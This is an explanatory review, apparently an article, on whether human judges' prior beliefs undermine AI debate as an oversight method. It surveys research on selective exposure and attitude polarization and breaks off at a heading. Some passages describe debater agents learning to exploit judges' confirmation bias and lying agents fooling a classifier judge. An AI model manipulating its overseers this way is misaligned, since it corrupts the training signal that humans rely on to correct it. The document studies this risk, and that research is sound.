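# Do Opposing Arguments Change the Minds of Human Judges in AI Debate? Evidence from Research on Selective Exposure and Attitude Change

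## How AI debate works and how a judge's prior belief could defeat it

AI debate is one of several proposed approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of how a weaker supervisor can reliably check a more capable AI system. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question that a human judge usually couldn't answer alone, and the judge decides which answer is correct.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or rank an AI system's outputs, and training pushes the system towards the kind they rated highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. When they can't, as with a long proof or a diagnosis in a field they never studied, training rewards whatever looks right to them. Debate helps the rater by adding a second system that is rewarded for exposing mistakes in the first system's answer.

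People rarely come to a question with no opinion, though. Someone judging a debate on the safety of nuclear power may have held a view on it for years. If that view decides the verdict whatever the debaters argue, the debate does nothing to correct the judge, and training on the verdicts teaches the systems to agree with what the judge already thought. Psychologists and political scientists have run experiments for decades on how people treat arguments against their beliefs, but experiments on the judges of AI debates are fewer and more recent. Whether the older findings apply to these judges depends a good deal on what they see and do during a debate.

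### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described debate as a game between two AI agents with a human judge. It has five steps:

1. Both agents receive the same question.
2. Each agent states its answer.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent won.
5. The verdict becomes the training reward. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so training pushes each agent to raise its own chance of winning.

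The judge follows a plain instruction, such as to pick "the agent who said the most useful true thing" as the winner. Once training is over, developers can stop after the second step and take an agent's answer, but the verdicts still matter because they shaped the agents during training. Irving and colleagues expected human time to be scarce, so they suggested training another model to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates. Any habit that the human judges share would then affect many debates that no human read.

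"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge deciding where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, proposes Alaska. The other, Bob, proposes Bali, which is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither side has anything left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge has not seen a full list of the considerations for and against each place, but the paper argues that this isn't necessary, because a skilled Alice would have used a stronger objection to Bali if one existed. It compares this to Go, where an amateur who cannot assess a professional's individual moves can still see who won the game. However, the example depends on a judge whose mind can be changed by arguments, since this judge leans towards Bali, switches to Alaska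 and switches back within four statements.

A result from complexity theory supports this intuition. Suppose a simple algorithm that runs in polynomial time replaces the human judge. If one agent presents an answer and the algorithm checks it, the algorithm can settle any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If two agents debate perfectly, the same algorithm can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is thought to be much larger. But the algorithm applies a fixed check and has no prior opinion about the answer, so the theorem offers little reassurance about judges who have one.

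When the judge is a person, the proposal rests on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, the best way to win is to be honest. AI systems in 2018 could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, two agents that saw the whole image each committed in advance to a digit, then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The agent arguing for the true digit won 88.9% of the time.

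In the original design, neither agent has to lie, and both may give the same answer. Experimenters usually assign one agent the true answer and the other a false one, as Irving and colleagues did with the digits, so that they can count how often the true answer wins.

### Consultancy, the usual comparison

A high score in a debate experiment doesn't show that the second debater helped, because judges might have done as well with one adviser. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) therefore compared debate with an arrangement they named consultancy. The judge sees two possible answers but talks to only one expert, the consultant. The experimenters randomly assign the consultant one of the answers to defend, so the consultant argues for the wrong one about half the time. To keep the amount of argument equal, the consultant may write twice as much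 per round as a single debater.

Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the judge hears from a single unreliable expert and nobody contradicts that expert. A judge who always trusts the consultant will score 50%. This is harsher than ordinary use, because a real AI system may well be right more often than not. Some researchers prefer open consultancy, a variant in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used this variant in *Confirmation bias* because they wanted to study judges who know that the system is usually right.

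If a judge starts with a mistaken belief, a consultant assigned to the wrong answer will tell them what they already think, and no one will argue the other side. In a debate, the judge always gets the opposing case but may not give it any weight.

### Debate as an amplifier

Irving and colleagues asked from the start whether any argument by Bob could succeed if Alice opened with a falsehood that the judge already believed. A debate follows only one line of argument, and Bob's line may depend on premises that both agents accept but the judge rejects. People are also subject to belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by how believable its conclusion is instead of by its logic. OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), warned that human judges might "believe whatever they want to believe".

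A year later, Irving and Askell (2019) turned this worry into a general argument in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They reasoned that debate amplifies a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. If a judge has a bias but will correct for it once told, an honest debater can point it out, and the judge reaches a better verdict than they could have alone. Debate also helps a judge who can check facts but doesn't know which ones to check. But a judge with too much confirmation bias accepts misleading sources that support the answer they favour and refuses to hear why those sources are wrong. Because training rewards debaters only for winning, the best strategy against such a judge is to exploit the bias, and an agent trained on those verdicts will learn to do it.

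If debate helps strong judges and harms weak ones, there should be a level of judging ability above which it works and below which it fails. Irving and Askell did not know which side of that threshold people fall on. They acknowledged in a footnote that the threshold model "is only intuition". They wrote that the region between working and failing might be very wide, or that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them.

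The second possibility seems more serious when judges have prior beliefs. Someone who judges well when the dispute is about a story they have never read could judge badly when it is about gun control. If so, judging ability depends on the question as well as the person, and a good record on neutral questions would be weak evidence of how well someone judges contested ones.

The digits experiment contains a small instance of the harmful kind of amplification. The classifier's errors had no obvious pattern when the pixels were random, but when a skilled liar chose half of them, the successful lies clustered on two digits, because it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because the rules let the agents reveal only non-black pixels, so they could not prove that a stroke was missing. The judge still made far fewer errors overall,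 but the remaining ones were concentrated where it was weakest. A human judge's errors would plausibly concentrate on questions where the judge holds firm but false beliefs.

Researchers still treat this as an open problem. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate and looks for protocols that would tolerate some of it. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists judges' "idiosyncratic priors" among the ways people could introduce systematic error into a training signal. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues including Irving, counts biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision.

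### Four things that go by the name of confirmation bias

Irving and Askell warned about "confirmation bias", but the term covers several behaviours, and debate does not affect them all in the same way. A typical definition, in FORRT's glossary entry *Confirmation bias*, includes how people seek, interpret, favour and recall information. The psychology paper *A New Method for Re-Analyzing Evaluation Bias* separates seeking information from evaluating it, and lists overlapping labels that researchers have used, including myside bias, congeniality bias and boomerang effect. For a judge in a debate, four things need separate names.

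Selective exposure is choosing to read or hear material that agrees with one's existing view. A person who opens articles from only one side of a dispute is doing this, but may still judge opposing arguments fairly when they encounter them.

Biased assimilation happens after a person has read the evidence on both sides. They rate evidence as stronger when it supports what they already think. For example, they might notice the flaws in a study that contradicts their view but overlook the same flaws in one that supports it.

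Backlash occurs when evidence against a belief leaves a person more convinced of it. This would be the worst case for debate, because better arguments from the honest debater would make a mistaken judge more confident in the wrong answer.

The fourth is holding a strong prior belief while weighing the evidence fairly. Someone who is nearly certain and hears a decent objection should become only a little less certain. This looks like stubbornness to an observer, but it need not involve any error of reasoning. *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain* (2019) argues that the evidence usually cited against a related idea does not convincingly refute it. The idea is that healthy people form beliefs in a roughly Bayesian way, combining what they already believed with what they learn as probability theory requires.

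Debate is designed to address selective exposure by putting both sides in the transcript, so the judge doesn't choose which side to read. A judge can still skim, though, or stop early in formats that allow it. The other three ways a prior belief could defeat debate remain. A judge who reads all of the opposing case can still discount it, react against it, or weigh it properly and find that it isn't enough to change their mind.

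### A rule for keeping them apart

A small formula makes the differences easier to see:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^k

Odds are another way of writing a probability, so a 20% belief is odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds are the judge's odds on an answer before the debate, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. A ratio of 3 means that the judge would be three times as likely to see this transcript if the answer were true as if it were false. The exponent k describes how much weight the judge gives that evidence. At k = 1 the judge weighs it fairly, as Bayes' rule requires. Between 0 and 1 the judge discounts it, at 0 the debate has no effect, and below 0 there is backlash.

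Economists use exponents like k. *Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2024) fits one to people's guesses about the mix of coloured balls in an urn, to describe their behaviour without claiming that they do such sums in their heads. An experimenter can calculate exactly how strong the evidence from an urn is, but nobody can do that for a debate transcript, so k is only an illustrative device here. A single k is also cruder than biased assimilation because it discounts welcome and unwelcome evidence equally, while a biased judge would have a lower k for unwelcome evidence. Gonzalez-Fernandez handles this with a separate term that depends on how well the new evidence agrees with the prior.

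Suppose judges rule for whichever answer they think more likely, and one judge gives the true answer a 20% chance before reading a transcript that favours it 3 to 1. If the judge weighs the transcript fairly, the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of 43%. The judge has moved 23 points towards the truth but still rules for the wrong answer. With k = 0.5, the judge ends at about 30%. A judge who started at 50% and weighed the same transcript fairly would end at 75% and rule correctly. Under the same assumption about rulings, the table adds a case of backlash and a case in which the liar argued better.

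| Belief in the true answer before | Transcript favours | k | Belief after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | the truth, 3 to 1 | 1 | 43% | wrong, as before |
| 20% | the truth, 3 to 1 | 0.5 | 30% | wrong, as before |
| 20% | the truth, 3 to 1 | −0.5 | 13% | wrong, as before |
| 50% | the truth, 3 to 1 | 1 | 75% | right, after starting undecided |
| 60% | the falsehood, 3 to 1 | 1 | 33% | wrong, after starting right |

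The first three judges return the same verdict for different reasons, and the remedies differ too. Evidence stronger than 4 to 1 will change the fair-minded judge's verdict, but the judge with k = 0.5 needs evidence stronger than 16 to 1. Stronger evidence for the truth moves the judge with a negative k further away from it. We can't identify the reason for a verdict from the judge's final probability alone. A judge who ends at 30% may have started at 20% and discounted the transcript, or started at 12.5% and weighed it fairly.

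An experiment on debate therefore has to measure movement, verdict and accuracy separately. To measure movement, experimenters need the judge's probability before and after the debate. The verdict changes only if that probability crosses 50%, so the size of the movement alone doesn't show whether the verdict changed. To measure accuracy, experimenters need a question whose answer they already know, because a reversal can be corrective (from wrong to right) or harmful (from right to wrong, as with the last judge in the table). They also need to know what judges believed beforehand, since judges who were already right will score well even if the debate taught them nothing. Later experiments, including *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), recorded these prior beliefs for that reason.

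## When people choose which side to read

The idea that people avoid opposing material goes back to psychologist Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance. As Sude and Knobloch-Westerwick (2022) explain in *Selective Exposure and Attention*, Festinger thought that people feel discomfort when two of their beliefs conflict, or when credible information contradicts one of them. The discomfort grows with the importance of the belief. He predicted that people would seek information that reduces it and avoid information that increases it.

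An early test supported the prediction that people prefer to hear arguments they agree with. Adams (1961) asked mothers whether heredity or environment mattered more in a child's development, then offered them a speech for either view, and they overwhelmingly chose the speech that matched their own view. But when Freedman and Sears reviewed 14 research reports in 1965, they found that laboratory experiments contradicted the prediction about as often as they supported it. Freedman and Sears thought people's everyday reading was one-sided mainly because material they already agree with is more common around them.

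Many researchers then gave up on the idea of selective exposure. Reviews by Cotton and Frey in the mid-1980s revived it for certain conditions, such as strong commitment to a view, and interest grew again once cable television and the internet let people choose partisan news. The evidence on news habits is still mixed. Brenes Peralta (2017) concludes in *Two sides to every story* that only a small group of partisans gets its news overwhelmingly from sources it agrees with, and that most people don't avoid the other side.

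### How strong the preference is

Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009) measured the effect in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants. Each study started from a person's existing attitude, belief or behaviour (smoking, for example) and then offered a choice between agreeing and opposing material. Participants usually chose from a list of article titles or summaries, most often two on each side. Hart and colleagues left out studies that offered only one side, because a voter who skips articles critical of a candidate may be skipping political news in general. They also left out studies of how people interpret or remember what they read, so their estimate covers only which material people choose.

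On average, people preferred material they agreed with by 0.36 standard deviations, or an odds ratio of 1.92. Someone choosing between two articles would have a 66% chance of picking the one they agreed with, compared with 50% if they had no preference, so about a third of such choices would still go to the opposing side. The results varied between studies by much more than chance would explain.

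Hart and colleagues explained this variation by two motives: people want to defend their views, and they want those views to be accurate. For each factor, the table gives their results from studies that varied it. Here d is the preference for agreeing material, measured in standard deviations, and a group is one experimental condition or subsample.

| Factor | d when high | d when low | Groups (high, low) |
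|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the issue to lasting values | 0.80 | 0.33 | 6, 6 |
| Closed-mindedness | 0.69 | 0.11 | 6, 6 |
| Commitment to the view | 0.43 | 0.15 | 54, 9 |
| Confidence in the view | 0.19 | 0.53 | 30, 20 |
| Quality of the agreeing material | 0.55 | −0.01 | 8, 8 |
| Quality of the opposing material | 0.38 | 0.13 | 8, 8 |

Commitment and confidence work in opposite directions. Commitment, which can come from putting a lot of effort into a view or expecting to defend it before an audience, makes people choose more material that agrees with them, while confident people choose less of it. Hart and colleagues suggest that people who doubt they could answer a challenge have more reason to avoid one. A very confident judge might therefore read the opposing case willingly.

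Quality mostly meant the expertise of the source, such as an economics professor rather than a 15-year-old on a financial decision. The preference for agreeing material was larger when the opposing material was good, whereas people who mainly wanted accuracy should have been drawn to good opposing articles. But this is one of the less reliable results in the table. It is no longer significant under a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ from study to study, and the result for confidence becomes borderline.

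### When people prefer the opposing side

The preference reversed, to d = −0.39, when the opposing material was more useful for a task participants had to do. With an effect of that size, about two people in three would choose the opposing article from a pair. The estimate comes from 11 groups, seven of which leaned towards the opposing side. The largest reversals came from an experiment by Hillis and Crano in which people with pro-choice views had to prepare a pro-life talk. Several of the other groups were preparing for a debate.

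Hart and colleagues read this as evidence that people seek accuracy. But these participants needed the opposing arguments to use or rebut them, which is different from wanting to know who is right. Sude and Knobloch-Westerwick similarly question how researchers in this field have typically inferred a wish for accuracy whenever the preference for agreeing material shrank.

More direct tests of that wish have had less encouraging results. In the meta-analysis, the preference was about as strong when an issue had real consequences for the participant (0.39) as when it had none (0.35). Sude and Knobloch-Westerwick also describe an experiment by Winter and colleagues (2016), who told some participants that accurate reasoning would matter in an upcoming discussion and offered a $50 gift card for the best and most accurate arguments. Those participants still favoured articles they agreed with. They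 may have wanted to be accurate and assumed the articles on their own side were better.

### How long people read, and what the reading does

A choice from a list is a crude measure of what people read, since someone can open an article and close it again. Westerwick and colleagues (2017) instead logged reading time in seconds. Their 120 participants browsed search results with articles on both sides of four political topics. The experimenters attributed some articles to unbiased sources and others to sources with a clear political slant, and measured participants' attitudes before browsing, immediately after and two days later.

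Participants spent more time on articles they agreed with, whatever the source. For health care, the first topic, this difference was not statistically significant, and people spent longer on the results page familiarizing themselves with it. Reading the agreeing articles strengthened participants' attitudes, and the effect was still present two days later.

Sude and Knobloch-Westerwick report that, in an experiment Knobloch-Westerwick worked on, opposing articles persuaded the people who chose to read them if the source was neutral, but not if it was slanted. Agreeing articles from slanted sources did persuade people.

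This could be a problem for debate, because the judge knows that both debaters are advocates. The participants in this experiment discounted slanted sources only when they disagreed with them. A judge might likewise read the entire case of the debater they disagree with and dismiss it as advocacy, without discounting the other debater's case. This is a guess, since political outlets have reputations that an AI debater lacks.

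Participants' thinking style also affected how strongly they favoured articles they agreed with and how they divided their time between slanted and unbiased sources. In another experiment on online political news, with 156 Americans, people who scored higher on cognitive reflection (the habit of checking an intuitive answer) and on need for cognition (a taste for effortful thought) favoured their own side more. If that holds for judges, choosing thoughtful people won't by itself produce even-handed reading.

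*Political Online Information Searching in Germany and the United States* (Knobloch-Westerwick, Mothes and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar experiment. Before the 2013 German election, 121 people had two minutes to read about each of four topics, with two articles for and two against. Across the four topics, they spent 200 seconds on the side they agreed with and 166 on the opposing side. In a parallel study before the 2012 US election, 227 Americans spent 243 seconds on the side they agreed with and 148 seconds, or 38% of their reading time, on the opposing side.

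German participants who read more of the opposing side ended with weaker attitudes on all four topics, and the earlier US study had found the same pattern. This would be encouraging for debate if the opposing articles caused the change, but they may not have. Participants chose what to read, so those who looked at the other side may have been the ones who already had doubts. Time was also short, so reading more of one side meant reading less of the other. The German coefficients for the two sides are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign (0.45 and −0.44 for the minimum wage), so we can't tell whether opposing articles weakened attitudes or whether these participants had just read fewer agreeing ones.

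### Attitudes that drift towards neutral

Across the four topics, the German participants' attitudes weakened by an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, even though they had spent more time reading articles that supported their views. Support for a minimum wage fell from 85% to 75%, and some participants changed sides.

Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2024) saw a similar drift in *Are you always ignoring attitude-challenging messages?*, an eye-tracking experiment in China. They used social topics in which readers had little personal stake, and varied whether the news feed mostly agreed or mostly disagreed with the reader. Readers were more interested in whichever side had fewer posts, and whether they agreed with a post mattered less. People who started with a view moved towards neutral, particularly when the feed mostly agreed with them, and attitudes didn't become more extreme under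 any version of the feed.

Tian and colleagues had expected balanced reading because the stakes were low and because they believe a Confucian ideal of moderation still shapes how Chinese readers think. An experiment with only Chinese readers and only low-stakes topics can't separate these two explanations. Some of the drift in both experiments may also be regression to the mean, because people who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one next time, even if they read nothing in between.

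Since the questions were matters of policy or opinion with no answer key, neither experiment can tell us whether people moved towards the truth.

### Which side people read first

Someone can give both sides equal time and still favour one by reading it first. In *The Sequential Exposure Bias*, Hepler (2014) found that people tend to read agreeing information before opposing information, for both unfamiliar consumer products and social topics such as civil rights. Whatever they read first had more influence on their final attitude, so it stayed closer to their initial one. This is probably because people use the first set of arguments to find flaws in the second.

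The tendency was stronger among participants whom Hepler had motivated to defend their attitudes. Hepler also wanted to test whether a desire for accuracy would weaken the tendency, but found no way to create that desire. Together with the gift-card experiment, this suggests that telling judges to be accurate may have less effect than expected.

### When the judge receives both sides

Debate judges receive both cases, so they don't make the choice that Hart and colleagues measured. The protocol also sets the reading order. If experimenters vary which debater opens, this should remove the advantage that people give their own side by reading it first.

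A judge given both sides can still skim one, and the transcript won't record it. If judges can ask questions, they also choose whom to question. A judge could use every question to invite the debater they favour to say more, or to attack the other one. Experimenters could check for both behaviours by logging how long judges spend reading each side and counting the questions they ask each debater.

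None of these studies used debate judges, so we can only infer which moderators apply to them. The task itself probably makes judges more willing to read the opposing side. They have to compare two cases, so the opposing one is useful to them in roughly the way that reversed readers' preference for material they agreed with in the meta-analysis. A question about an unfamiliar story also involves no commitment and touches few values. If the question is about abortion or gun control, however, judges bring commitments and values to it, and the studies above give little reason to think that a bonus for correct verdicts would cancel their influence.

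Asking judges to justify themselves might help or harm, depending on when they are asked. According to Sude and Knobloch-Westerwick, telling people that they will have to justify their opinions carefully to a third party is particularly effective at making them consider the evidence more evenly. But Hart and colleagues treated justifying an existing view as a source of commitment, which increases people's preference for material that agrees with them. Both could be true if people weigh evidence more fairly before a judgement they expect to justify, but become more committed to one they have already defended. If so, experimenters should record a judge's prior belief as a number and wait until the verdict to ask for reasons.

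Findings about articles also may not fully apply to debate transcripts, which present both sides together. Brenes Peralta points out that research on selective exposure has mostly used one-sided messages and paid little attention to two-sided texts. People who do read the opposing side may still judge it unfairly. In an experiment by Schwind and Buder (2012), described by Sude and Knobloch-Westerwick, students read about neuroenhancement, and some received a recommendation to visit a web page that opposed their view. The recommendation led them to open more opposing pages whether the experimenters had put them in a cooperative or a competitive frame of mind, but the competitive students were biased against those pages when they evaluated them.

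## When partisans are shown mixed evidence: the 1979 capital punishment study and its successors

The competitive students in that experiment opened opposing pages and then judged them harshly. The best-known study of how people treat opposing evidence once they have read it is *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, from Stanford University. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one favoring each side. They predicted that people would accept the research they agreed with, criticize the rest, and end up further apart than before.

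### What the students read and reported

Lord and colleagues first asked 151 undergraduates in class whether they favoured capital punishment, whether they thought it deterred crime, and whether they thought research supported their opinion. They then picked 48 with strong and consistent views, half in favour and half against, so nobody in the experiment was undecided.

The two studies the students read were fictitious. One compared crime rates in states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. Some students read a before-and-after study that supported deterrence and a neighbouring-states study that contradicted it. The rest read versions with the findings swapped, so a general preference for one method couldn't explain the results.

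Guess and Coppock (2020) reran the study with random assignment. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* reproduces an adapted version of one text, which compares ten pairs of neighbouring states. In eight pairs, the state with the death penalty had the higher murder rate. Critics quoted in the text object that ten other pairs might have given the opposite result, and the researchers who made the comparison reply with a second set, in which the pattern holds for seven pairs out of ten. The text reads a little like a short debate, with a claim, an objection and a reply.

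Each student went through the same steps:

1. They read a card with one study's result and reported how much their views had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8.
2. They read a second card with the study's method and criticisms of it, then rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was.
3. They wrote a short essay explaining their answers.
4. They reported again how much their views had changed.
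5. They repeated all of this with the other study.

Half the students read the study favouring deterrence first. The table gives average answers, with positive changes meaning more support for capital punishment.

| Question | Study | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well done | for deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done | against deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing | for deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
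| How convincing | against deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change, result only | for deterrence | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Reported change, result only | against deterrence | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Reported change, after details and criticism | for deterrence | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| Reported change, after details and criticism | against deterrence | 0.7 | −0.8 |

The evidence for biased assimilation comes from how participants rated the two studies. Supporters of capital punishment rated the study they agreed with about three points higher than the other one. Opponents also rated the study they agreed with higher, by about two points, but still gave it a rating close to zero.

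Attitude polarization is a claim about the attitudes people end up with, and the evidence for it comes from the changes in attitude that participants reported. After reading everything, supporters reported moving a total of 1.5 points towards capital punishment, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points away from it.

However, after reading only the results, both groups reported moving in the direction of the evidence. They diverged once they had read the details and criticisms, when supporters reported becoming more supportive even after the study that opposed their view. If those reports are accurate, the criticism may have given people a reason to dismiss whatever they disliked. That would be a problem for debate, where almost every argument comes with a rebuttal.

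### Why the reported changes prove little

Nobody measured the students' attitudes a second time to check their reports of change. A student who scored 6 out of 7 in favour of the death penalty might report a shift of two points in favour and still score 6 if asked the original question again. The student may have meant only that their own side's study was more convincing, which the ratings already showed.

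The experiment also had no control group. Every student read both studies, so we can't tell whether the mixed evidence caused any change in attitudes. Thinking about a topic may be enough to make attitudes more extreme. *Attitudinal Responses to Mixed Evidence* (Barber, 2012) describes an experiment by Tesser and Cowan (1975) in which people read a few adjectives about an imaginary person. Those who then spent 90 seconds thinking about the person ended with more extreme opinions than those who spent the time on unrelated questions. The Stanford students thought about capital punishment for much longer and wrote essays on it.

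Guess and Coppock consider the missing control group the more serious of the two problems, since even a perfect measure of change wouldn't show what caused it. They also question the term "biased assimilation", because a low rating of a study doesn't show that a reader failed to take in the evidence. A reader can think a study is poor and still become slightly less sure of their own view.

A low rating isn't necessarily unfair, either. If a thermometer reads 40°C on a snowy day, it is probably broken. Similarly, someone with good reasons to believe that the death penalty deters murder can reasonably suspect a flaw in a study that finds the opposite.

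### What changed when researchers measured attitudes twice

Miller, McHoskey and colleagues used both measures on the same people in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (1993). As Barber describes it, participants rated their position on capital punishment or affirmative action from −50 to 50, read arguments for both sides, reported how much they had changed, and then rated their position again. The experimenters counted anyone beyond 35 in either direction as extreme.

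Biased assimilation was substantial on both issues and stronger among people with extreme views. On capital punishment, the extreme group generally reported that their views had hardened, while moderates reported that theirs had softened. But according to the two position ratings, the extreme group had not become more extreme, while the moderates, by Barber's account, had. If so, the moderates were wrong about the direction in which their views had moved.

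Part of this could come from the scale, because someone who starts at 45 can become only five points more extreme. But Miller and colleagues state in their abstract that the before-and-after measure did not indicate polarization. On affirmative action, participants didn't report polarization either.

Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, argued that researchers had been counting two different changes as polarization. One is a move from a moderate position to an extreme one, which they regarded as genuine polarization. The other is a move from neutral to moderate, which they called "articulating a position". In their data, genuine polarization did occur after mixed evidence, but infrequently. They also had evidence that the changes came from thinking about the topic and didn't require new evidence.

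Their distinction is useful for debate. A judge who moves from undecided to favouring one answer has become more extreme in a statistical sense, but debate is supposed to do this. An experimenter who measured only the spread of judges' opinions would mistake it for a failure.

Barber also describes careful experiments that did find polarization. Harton and Latané (1997) measured attitudes before and after, with a control group that only rated the issues twice. Other participants read mixed evidence, thought about the issues, or did both. Reading mixed evidence made attitudes more extreme, particularly among people who had initially considered the issues unimportant. Thinking alone did not, which conflicts with Kuhn and Lao's explanation.

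This result also limits Guess and Coppock's claim that no replication of the 1979 study using before-and-after measures has found polarization. The claim may be true of close replications, but Harton and Latané did find polarization on topics such as school vouchers. Their participants may have been forming an opinion on something they had hardly considered before, which is closer to what Kuhn and Lao called articulating a position.

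The topic may also matter. In *Evaluating 'Pros' And 'Cons'* (1998), 24 students at the University of Sussex read six arguments for and six against both animal experimentation and a new supermarket. None of the six students with firm views on animal experimentation changed their rating. Of the ten with firm views on where to shop, six changed theirs, five of them to a less extreme one. The groups were tiny and the difference between topics was not statistically reliable, but the pattern fits the meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues, in which the preference for agreeing material was stronger on issues tied to lasting values.

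### Affirmative action and gun control

*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) provides the strongest evidence that balanced arguments can harden attitudes. It starts from the idea that political concepts are "hot", meaning that they evoke feelings. On this view, a person who sees the name Hillary Clinton feels liking or dislike before recalling that she was a senator, and that feeling influences how they handle what they read next.

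Taber and Lodge ran two experiments with undergraduates, both on affirmative action and gun control. They objected that Lord and colleagues had relied on participants' own reports of attitude change, so they measured attitudes before and after the tasks. In one task, participants chose which arguments to read, knowing only the source, such as the National Rifle Association. In the other, everyone received arguments for and against a policy and rated the strength of each. Participants also wrote down their thoughts about arguments they had read.

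The experimenters told participants to put their feelings aside and be fair, but the participants still rated arguments they agreed with as stronger. In their written thoughts, they argued against the opposing case and let their own side's arguments pass with little scrutiny, which may explain the ratings. When they could choose their sources, they tended to pick ones that shared their view. In *Considering the opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston tried a more specific instruction than to be fair.

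Attitudes became more extreme mainly among people who started with the strongest views and those who knew most about politics. Knowledgeable people may have more material for counterarguments. This would be a problem for debate, since knowledge of the subject is an obvious quality to look for in a judge.

The before-and-after measure deals with one weakness of the 1979 study, but the other remains because there was no control group that read no arguments. The choosing task is also a less reliable guide to debate, since people who read mostly their own side and then became more extreme may have been responding in an ordinary way to one-sided evidence. The rating task is much closer to what a debate judge does.

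### How much belief counts against quality

In all of these experiments, people rated arguments they agreed with more highly, as they did in later work on other topics. In *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2014), people who believed that violent video games cause aggression rated a study that found an effect at 4.71 and one that found none at 3.21. Sceptics gave the same studies 3.36 and 4.15. But if the two arguments are equally good, such ratings can't show whether a much better argument would overcome the bias.

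Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role*, varied both at once. In three experiments, participants rated eight political claims, such as "abortion should be legal", for how true they thought each was. They also rated the quality of one argument for each claim. The good arguments gave relevant statistics or causes, while the bad ones used circular reasoning or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition.

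Participants could tell good arguments from bad ones, but their own beliefs affected their ratings more. In the first experiment, the effect of belief was roughly three times that of quality, according to Hedrih (2025) in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. In the second, half the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs, with no apparent difference in the results. So the bias doesn't seem to depend on people being reminded of their beliefs just before they rate the arguments.

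The third experiment included arguments that contradicted themselves. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants preferred the version whose conclusion matched their own leaning. Party labels can have a similar effect. In a German experiment by Greitemeyer and colleagues (2009), which Barber describes, voters found statements more convincing under their own party's name, even when the rival party had made them. AI debaters have no party, but each defends a stated answer, which a judge could use as a label.

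In a follow-up, *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025), 112 Americans rated 75-word arguments that were either good or self-contradictory. On a six-point scale, they rated the good ones 0.68 points higher on average. Each step on the seven-point belief scale added about 0.20 points, so the gap between people at opposite ends was about 1.2 points, larger than the gap between good and self-contradictory arguments.

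That comparison depends on the materials, because it compares the full range of belief with one particular difference in quality. A wider gap between the good and bad arguments would have made quality look more important. Belief also showed no sign of changing how well people distinguished good arguments from bad ones. Participants who rejected a claim gave lower ratings to every argument for it but still preferred the good ones.

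### From ratings to verdicts

These ratings matter for debate because a judge's verdict can itself be a rating. Irving and colleagues instruct the judge to pick the agent who said the most useful true thing, which means comparing the quality of two cases. The judge would be reporting a belief if they instead stated the probability that each answer is correct.

The follow-up's averages give a rough idea of when bias would change the first kind of verdict. Suppose one debater makes a good argument for the true answer and the other makes a self-contradictory argument for the false one. Suppose also that the judge doubts the true answer exactly as much as they believe the false one. A judge one step from neutral would rate the good argument 0.28 points higher than the self-contradictory one. At two steps they would rate it 0.12 points lower, and at three steps 0.52 points lower. So a mistaken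 judge would choose correctly only if their belief was mild. However, participants rated arguments one at a time, and a judge who compares them side by side might notice the contradiction more easily.

Mixed evidence is a poor way to answer the separate question of whether prior belief stops people from changing their minds. Suppose one study favours deterrence 3 to 1 and the other counts against it 3 to 1. A reader who weighs both fairly ends where they started, because the two cancel out, and so does a reader who ignores both. To tell these readers apart, an experimenter has to give evidence that leans one way to some people, chosen at random, and withhold it from the rest.

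## Randomized tests of whether opposing evidence backfires

Guess and Coppock ran three experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment. In each, they surveyed people first and invited them back later for the experiment, so they knew who supported and who opposed the policy before anyone saw evidence. They then randomly assigned the evidence each person saw. People mostly moved in the direction of the evidence, including those whose initial views it contradicted.

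### How to measure backlash

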